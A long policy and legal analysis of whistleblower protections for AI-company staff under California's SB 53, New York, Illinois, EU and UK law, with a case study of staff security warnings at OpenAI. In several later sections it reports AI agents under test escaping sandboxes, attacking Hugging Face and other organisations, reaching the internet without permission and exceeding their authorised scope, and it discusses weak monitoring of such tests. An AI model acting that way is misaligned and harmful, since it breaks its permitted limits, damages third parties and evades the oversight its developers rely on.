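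If a product engineer who designs menus for the company's chatbot found the file instead, the new protection would not apply to him, because he is not responsible for critical safety incidents. But the act expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations under section 1102.5, and a breach of the framework is a violation of state law, so he could bring a similar case on the same evidence.

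The two engineers would be in different positions if the framework said only that access was "appropriate". She could still try to show that the exposed weights posed a catastrophic danger, but showing this would not help him, because section 1102.5 does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

A consultant from an outside security firm would probably have no protection under either law, so the company could end the firm's contract the day after the report. Trade-secret immunity might prevent a lawsuit over a confidential report to the attorney general, but it would not restore the contract. However, someone the company calls a contractor may have the same rights as the staff if they do ordinary engineering under a manager's direction, because California generally presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

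### The known cases under SB 53

Kim would have had a better case if xAI had dismissed him four months later. By then he worked full-time on safety, and his warnings that Grok might help people make biological weapons closely match the definition of catastrophic risk. His report on racial bias falls outside that definition, so he would still have needed another law for that part.

California's law would cover only part of Aschenbrenner's memo. If OpenAI had published a framework with clear limits on access to weights, he could have compared its practice with those limits. For his warning about the theft of algorithmic secrets to be covered, the theft would have had to qualify as a catastrophic danger, and a stolen training method is less directly linked to mass casualties than a stolen model.

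The act was in force when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who were probably covered employees, in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. That warning could concern both a catastrophic danger and the framework's section on oversight. But OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak's messages to METR would not be protected, because METR is a private organisation. If he showed that his internal warnings contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the messages alone.

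### Criticisms and reasons for the limits

Luskin argues that the act's definitions are unprecedented in whistleblower law and will make cases long and expensive. She also objects that the act leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. This gap is serious for security, since people often find an exposed file while looking for something else. Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap, but only for employees who can point to a violation.

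The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is also high. Sayidali and colleagues contrast it with the federal standard of "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. An employee who reported a belief that a model could help someone kill 40 people would not have reported a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The act also does not offer whistleblowers a financial award. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, the award for a single violation with a $1 million penalty would be at most $300,000. That is less than the reported median yearly pay of an Anthropic engineer, so awards would attract few reports unless the state also raised its penalties.

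Supporters of a narrow law can argue that covering more people would burden companies. Bommasani and colleagues thought that protecting contractors could improve accountability but might require companies to build additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. This is a reasonable argument for excluding contractors, but a weaker one for excluding product engineers, who can already report to managers and usually to a hotline.

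The legislature's findings explain some of the other limits. It wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It also found that employee reports could contain information that would threaten public safety if it became public. That is a good reason not to protect someone who gives a newspaper the details of an open vulnerability, but a weaker reason to exclude a former employee who tells one only that the company ignored its framework.

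Politics also limited what Wiener could pass after the veto. Meta, Google and OpenAI lobbied against even this milder bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom said the law balanced public safety with the growth of the industry.

### Enforcement and proposed changes in 2026

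As of late November 2026, no employee is publicly known to have sued under the act's retaliation section. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, which already faced a threat from the Trump administration's push for a single national policy (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The attorney general's first annual report may show whether employees have used the law confidentially.

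California has acted against a frontier developer, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

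Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 allows much larger penalties, but its definition of a critical safety incident would not easily cover an attack that injured nobody. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

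In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims. The public record links the suit to the attack and to incidents that OpenAI disclosed to the state, not to a report by an employee.

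On 18 November, four experts whom Newsom had asked to review the state's AI safety laws recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would help the consultant in the example and people like Saunders who speak after they leave, but would not by itself help the product engineer, an employee whose job the law doesn't cover.

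Another of their proposals could matter more for security. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards. If the legislature passed standards that included rules on access to model weights, a company could no longer limit what its staff may report by writing a vague framework.

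### New York and Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers. Employees there do not need a whistleblower section in the act, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects people who report violations of law, including breaches of the act. Section 740 separately protects reports of danger, with no minimum number of casualties. It covers employees in any job and individual contractors who are not employers themselves, so it would protect both engineers in the example and a self-employed consultant. Before going to a public body, they would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, although the law makes exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

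Illinois has a similar frontier AI law, SB 315, and there too a general statute, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, protects staff who report a breach. The Act also covers dangers that break no law, so Sayidali and colleagues are mistaken to call New York the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality. A product engineer in Chicago could therefore report the readable weights as a danger, to a supervisor or a government agency, even if the company's framework did not limit access. Few people are likely to benefit, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

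## The European Union's reporting rules

The European Union, like New York and Illinois, regulates AI developers in one law and protects the people who report them in another. The first is the AI Act, and the second is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an employee in Dublin relies on an Irish statute. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of those who report them.

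### When protection began

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had entered into force six days earlier. The law postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change Article 87 or the general start date.

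The postponement still reduces what people can report for now, because a company cannot break a duty that does not yet apply. It matters less for frontier developers, because their main duties concern general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Those duties have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply.

Employees had some protection before August 2026. Koivula and Koch note in a 2025 guide to the two laws that the Directive already covered breaches of EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. Protection is less certain for someone who reported a breach of the AI Act itself in June 2026 and lost their job in September, because Article 87 does not address that case.

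National laws may also lag behind the AI Act. When Koivula and Koch wrote, member states had yet to add it to their whistleblower statutes. An employee in a country that still has not done so could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. That is a good argument, but the employee might have to make it in court.

### People and breaches covered

The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The outside security consultant who had no protection in California would be protected under the Directive. Its list of retaliation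 includes ending a contract for services early and blacklisting someone across an industry, a common fear among AI workers.

A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas covered. The Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, and attempts to conceal a breach. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. The Directive does not cover a danger that neither breaks a rule nor defeats a rule's purpose, though member states may offer broader protection.

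### Security lapses that break the AI Act

Aschenbrenner would have struggled in an American court because no law required OpenAI to guard its research well. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

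The act does not define "adequate". Its preamble mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The corresponding rule in SB 53 does not mention algorithms, which were half of what Aschenbrenner's memo was about.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which came out in July 2025, is much more specific. Among other things, companies that sign it agree to:

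- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- let only the people and software that need the weights reach them, and audit that access at least every six months
- check the backgrounds of staff who could read or alter unreleased weights
- use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out
- have outsiders review the security

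These measures must protect against insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code does not expressly require the company to defend against foreign governments, the threat that worried Aschenbrenner most.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply with Article 55, while Meta has to show this some other way. Breaking the code is therefore good evidence of a breach of the act, though not automatically a breach. If 600 people at a signatory can open a file of unreleased weights and most of them have no need to, an engineer has reasonable grounds to report a breach, even if the company has never published a limit on access. Under SB 53, she would have needed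 either a published limit or a danger of catastrophe.

The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, an employee could hardly sue a company for not following them.

### Unreleased models

The weights in that example belong to an unreleased model, and it is uncertain how far the act covers such models. Under Article 2(8), the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. But the preamble calls for cybersecurity throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of the main training run. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use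 of a model.

The same doubt applies to test environments. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test as exactly what the EU wants to prevent. But a company could argue that evaluating a model before release counts as testing and is therefore exempt. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and a court might not apply it to a model that got out by accident. The company's argument would be weaker if the model was already on sale.

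An employee does not have to resolve any of this before reporting, because a reasonable belief that the act covered the lapse is enough.

### Internal, external and public reports

Employees may report to the company first or go straight to a public authority, but member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee believes there is no risk of retaliation.

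Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person what they have done or plan to do within three months of that acknowledgment. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, so the EU rules give its European staff deadlines that the policy does not. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

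The Directive also protects people who go to the press or the public, which American law seldom does, but only if one of three conditions holds:

1. They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
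3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

Weak protection of model weights could meet the second condition, since nobody can take back a stolen copy. But a folder that colleagues have been able to read for a year without incident may not look like an imminent danger. The person must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Telling a newspaper that 600 people can read the weights would probably pass that test, but disclosing the file's location would not.

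Private messages to an outside evaluator do not fit any of these channels. Even if the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked in Paris, the Directive would have given them little protection for the material they sent to METR.

### The burden of proof and the ban on waivers

In California an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but under the Directive they only have to show that they made a report and then suffered some detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

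This presumption has no 90-day limit, so a gap of several months like the one between Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal would not defeat it. But the employer may have a slightly easier task than in California, because the Directive does not require clear and convincing evidence. Employees can ask for interim relief while the case continues, and are entitled to full compensation if they win. Member states must also penalise companies that retaliate and people who knowingly report false information.

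Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment may waive these rights. The article expressly covers agreements to arbitrate future disputes, the kind of agreement that could keep a claim like Devin Kim's from a jury. OpenAI's former consent requirement could not limit a report under the Directive either. A company may still ask people to keep its secrets in general.

A person who reports properly is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. They are considerably safer under these rules than they would be in the United States.

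### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The tool accepted reports for eight months before Article 87 protected the people making them. Creatives Unite's report on the launch, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), mentioned the date when this protection would begin.

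The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool. People connected to the AI systems that the office supervises can also use it. Since the amending law, those systems include most whose developer also built the underlying model. Whistleblowers can report anonymously, write in any EU language and attach documents. They get a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions without giving their names.

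*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that the office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, says within 14 whether the matter is within its powers, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The office does not appear to have published figures on how many reports it has received or what became of them.

The office also has a complaints tool for the public, but it is unsuitable for an engineer with a security concern. Complainants must identify themselves, and according to Help Net Security, the tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, including the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

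The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. It also protects people who go public after an authority fails to act, but that rule refers to the deadlines for national authorities. Someone who hears nothing from the AI Office therefore cannot be certain that the rule would protect them if they went public.

A report could lead to a formal request for documents, an evaluation of the model, and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first requests to model providers in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about how companies protect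 their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. No public information connects the requests to a whistleblower. The office also has limited capacity, with 36 people in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### One engineer in Dublin and one in San Francisco

Suppose two engineers at the same American developer, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, find the folder of readable weights. Both write to the AI Office under their own names, and the company dismisses both.

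The Dublin engineer can sue in Ireland with the burden of proof on the company. The Directive protects her even though her employer is an Irish subsidiary and the weights are on a server in California, because it covers breaches at other organisations that a person deals with through work. A clause choosing California law would not help the company much, since EU rules on employment contracts preserve the basic protections of the country where someone normally works.

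Irish law also protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, so she might have a claim even if the AI Act did not cover unreleased models. She would do better to send such a report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts reports when no specialist authority exists. Koivula and Koch found in 2025 that Ireland had not yet designated a specialist authority for AI. An engineer in Paris would be in a similar position. French law protects reports of threats to the public interest, and the Defender of Rights, an independent authority, can redirect reports to the right body.

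The San Francisco engineer may use the same tool to report the same breach, but AIWI says that EU protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, so she gets none. American law gives her little protection for such a report. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports, and California's general statute does not mention breaches of foreign law. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover reports to European officials, so the company might sue her over technical details in her report. The AI Office pays no rewards that might compensate her.

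If the open folder also violates the company's SB 53 framework, she would be safer reporting it to California's attorney general, but the legal protection for that report would not necessarily cover one to the EU's AI Office. If she wants to use the European tool, anonymity is her best protection. The AI Office can demand documents from the company wherever it is based. The amending law also lets it inspect premises in connection with some AI systems, but only inside the EU.

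### The United Kingdom

The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers there who reasonably believe that they are reporting, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety, among other things. They can report to their employer or to a "prescribed person", a body the government has designated for a particular subject. As of 2025, the list included the Information Commissioner for personal data but no body for AI as such, and the government's AI Security Institute was not on it. To be protected, a DeepMind engineer who reported exposed weights to the institute would therefore have had to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures. These usually require that the person has already told the employer or has good reason to fear retaliation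 or a cover-up. The act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

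## Staff warnings at OpenAI before and after the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That autumn, two press investigations reported that OpenAI employees had been warning executives about weak security for months, and in some cases years. OpenAI answered some of the claims in detail and others only in general terms.

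### The e-mails about monitoring

The New York Times published its investigation on 29 September. Its reporters had seen the e-mails in which two employees complained about the monitoring of models under test and executives pointed to the release schedule. The two employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

The evidence for the e-mail exchange is good because the reporters read it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two employees, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss such matters. The newspaper dates the e-mails only to "months before" the attack and does not name the executives who answered. It also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of material, but not for doubting the messages.

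The answer the Times reported was about the schedule and did not address whether the two employees were right. The executives may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough, and a company cannot stop a test every time somebody worries about it.

Two OpenAI employees, perhaps the same two, said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months. In other messages, employees asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company either dismissed these questions or acted too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

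### Complaints from outside researchers

Named researchers outside OpenAI described a similar reception. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with help from a model made by its rival Anthropic. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters investigation, reports that three Hacktron researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the company's shared code. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

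In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, told the Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought was low given how serious it was.

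These accounts make the employees' complaints more believable, because outsiders had the same experience with no promotion or severance at stake. Wardle's case also suggests a less damning explanation for part of the problem, which is poor sorting of reports. Bug bounty programmes receive many worthless ones, and a company can miss a serious one among them even if its security chief would have acted on it.

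### Years of warnings to leaders and the board

Reuters published its investigation five weeks later, and AsiaOne republished it on 4 November as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and so before Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo. Employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

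The employees mainly argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. The size and complexity of the shared code repository may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, gave a reason for the neglect in a post on X under his own name. He wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. His post described the industry's incentives, not a particular fault at OpenAI.

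Reuters had less documentary evidence than the Times. Five people told Reuters about the long history of warnings, three described the lack of regular reviews of internal tools, and only one gave a figure for how many engineers OpenAI later moved to security. Some of them may also have spoken to the Times, so readers can't add up the sources in the two stories.

OpenAI's spokespeople, Drew Pusateri in the Times and Elana Widmann in the Reuters story, answered most of the points:

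| Claim | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Management put speed ahead of security | OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states |
| Anyone with access to the shared code could see details of many projects | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the shared one does not contain all the code or the model weights |
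| Research notes were too widely available | The company has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed |
| Nobody regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including test sandboxes | The company now reviews them regularly |
| Executives dismissed staff concerns | The company takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for them |
| OpenAI disregarded outside researchers | It took immediate action on the flaws they reported |

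The reply about the weights is the most important, because it means someone who broke into the shared repository would not automatically obtain a finished model. It does not establish how many people can access the place where the weights are stored, which was the subject of William Saunders's testimony in 2024. The reply about internal tools does not contradict the three sources, who were describing the past while OpenAI was describing the present. Pusateri also conceded that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the replies the Times printed, he did not dispute the e-mails or explain the executives' answer to them.

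### Whether the warnings matched the failures

A company with thousands of employees receives many warnings, and after any disaster some of them will seem to have predicted it. The two employees deserve more credit if they identified the weakness that mattered in July than if they only complained about the same part of the company.

The employees who warned about monitoring seem to have identified one of two weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Had OpenAI been watching its tests closely, it should have known sooner and might have stopped the agents partway. Its later review of past tests also found other cases in which models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed.

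The other weakness was in the isolation that should have kept the agents inside the test environment. The e-mails, as the Times describes them, were about monitoring and did not mention isolation. With better monitoring alone, OpenAI might have discovered the attack early but not prevented it.

The complaint about internal tools matches what happened in July less closely. Reuters' three sources worried that untested changes to the sandboxes left them open to outside attack. They did not predict that the danger would come from the models inside, though a regular review might have caught either kind of gap.

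The closest match is between the complaint about shared code and the Hacktron break-in, which has received far less attention than the attack on Hugging Face. Employees had said that anyone who could access the code could see too much of it. Hacktron took over a few employees' accounts and reached the repository. If OpenAI had given employees access only to the code they needed, the same break-in would probably have exposed less.

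### The hidden recording device

On 30 September, the day after the Times story, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

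The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that on 5 October he entered the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room. Prosecutors say he had used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met.

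OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, and that its own models had helped trace the device to him.

Officials initially presented the case as a national security threat. Reuters, citing a court filing, reported that Alfozan had been in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. But prosecutors later said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. They did report finding 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

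In November, Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to return him to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a later date.

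Former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. It fits their general fear that an insider might gather secrets, and the internal tool that allegedly gave Alfozan details about executives is an example of information being too easy to find. But none of the reported warnings was about hidden recorders or meeting rooms. In OpenAI's favor, it found the device within about two days and quickly identified a suspect.

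### The two e-mail writers under California law

No public report says that OpenAI punished the two employees. If it had dismissed them for their e-mails, their protection under SB 53 would have depended first on when they wrote them. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Times does not say exactly when the employees wrote the e-mails.

If the employees wrote after that, the executives would have been proper recipients, but protection would also have depended on the employees' jobs. Someone responsible for monitoring models under test would very probably be a covered employee. An engineer who maintained the test computers would have a weaker case, and one who noticed the missing monitoring by chance would probably have none.

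The employees could then have argued that they were reporting a catastrophic danger. The act's definition includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which is close to what worried them. But the act also sets a high threshold for casualties or damage, and no public account puts the harm from the July attack anywhere near it. The employees would have needed to show only that they had reasonable cause to expect a disaster, not that one followed, and test results showing strong hacking ability would have helped them.

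A breach of OpenAI's published safety framework would be easier to show. If the framework promised a certain level of monitoring during internal tests, and executives skipped it to meet a release date, the employees had a violation to report. Section 1102.5 would then also have protected them, whatever their jobs.

Without such a promise, section 1102.5 would have given them little help, because before July they could only predict that an unmonitored model might break into somebody's computers. Devin Kim's case against xAI has the same problem. An employee who sent the same e-mail in August could have pointed to a break-in that had already happened. It is doubtful that OpenAI itself committed a crime, since computer-crime laws usually punish only people who knew or intended what they were doing, but an engineer could reasonably have believed that it had broken some law. The later e-mail would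 therefore have had better legal protection, even though the earlier warning was more useful to the company.

### The people who spoke to reporters

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a conversation with a newspaper. The two e-mail writers appear to have been among the Times' sources, since the newspaper attributes the claim about missing protocols to them. The Times does not name them, but the OpenAI executives who received the e-mails know who sent them.

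If OpenAI had dismissed the employees in October, their e-mails might have been protected reports, but their interviews would not have been. If the employees showed that the e-mails had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed them for the interviews alone. It could have argued that it enforces its disclosure rules, citing the three safety researchers it dismissed that month for mishandling sensitive information. The employees could have replied that those researchers had also raised concerns, so their dismissals might instead show a pattern of dismissing staff who do so.

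Reuters does not say how many of its five sources still work at OpenAI. Former employees have no job there to lose, but their confidentiality agreements still bind them, and the company can make it harder for them to sell their shares. The sources described how OpenAI organised its code and reviewed its tools, but as far as the story shows, they revealed nothing that would help an intruder get in. Suing them for damages would be awkward for OpenAI because it discussed the same arrangements on the record in its reply.

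Hacktron and Objective-See had no protection under whistleblower law, because their researchers were not employees. Outsiders who test a company's defences usually rely on its bug bounty programme, which commonly includes a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. They could still be sued if the company decides that they went too far, and OpenAI at first objected to Hacktron's methods.

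### What changed at OpenAI, and what prompted it

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI made several large changes and officials opened inquiries. Most of these steps came before either investigation appeared in the press.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of certain engineers put to work on security | August | The July incidents |
| Two-week pause in some training | Announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
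| Senate inquiry | Early September | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Pause in training the most advanced models | Late September | A new failure to contain a model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 28 September | Findings by OpenAI's own researchers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Unclear; it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in July |
| California's investigation and lawsuit | Lawsuit filed 16 November | The attack and other incidents |
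| New security exercise and larger bug bounties | Announced 2 November | Probably both the incidents and the allegations |

The transfer of engineers may have been smaller than it sounds. Reuters' source said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes the company asking a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses, which would be a much smaller commitment than a permanent move. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* says they were product engineers. The Hugging Face attack and the Hacktron break-in both happened the month before, and nobody has attributed the decision to the employees' e-mails.

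In September, the week before the Times published, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. It announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models while it reviewed their behaviour. Executives may already have known what the reporters were asking about, but the new failure alone was sufficient reason to pause training.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the company acting on a warning from its own staff. The Times reported that it made the decision because of security concerns its researchers had raised. According to a Reuters report in September, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Months earlier, executives had told two employees that testing had to keep up with the release schedule, but this time the company gave up a planned release because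 of test results. Such results are harder to set aside than a complaint about how a test is run, and the executives hearing the researchers' concerns had just spent a summer explaining what an escaped model could do.

The press had its clearest effect in November. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced its next "security sprint", in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. OpenAI also raised its bug bounties. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a new maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, about 26 times what Hacktron received. The timing suggests the reporters' questions at least hastened the announcement, but OpenAI had described the work as a continuation of its earlier effort and might have announced it anyway.

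Officials were responding mainly to the attack. Reuters attributed the scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House, to the Hugging Face incident. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach, weeks before the Times revealed the e-mails. But Axios found that the FTC had begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so neither that disclosure nor the Times story of 29 September can have started the FTC's inquiry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September.

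The allegations could still change what investigators look for. An official who might otherwise treat the events of July as an accident that surprised everyone can use the e-mails to ask who read the warnings, what monitoring would have cost and whether anyone considered delaying the tests. The messages the Times saw would be obvious documents to demand from the company.

### Security failures at Anthropic, Google and Meta

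The Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which their most advanced AI left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI has the most known incidents, about a dozen, and experts told the newspaper that some of them were the most troubling. The counts depend partly on how hard each company looks for incidents and how much it discloses, so they are an uncertain basis for ranking the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, blamed the incidents on "very bad security" and sloppy training at OpenAI, but said other AI companies were not much better.

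In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Nobody has yet established that an insider stole technical secrets from OpenAI.

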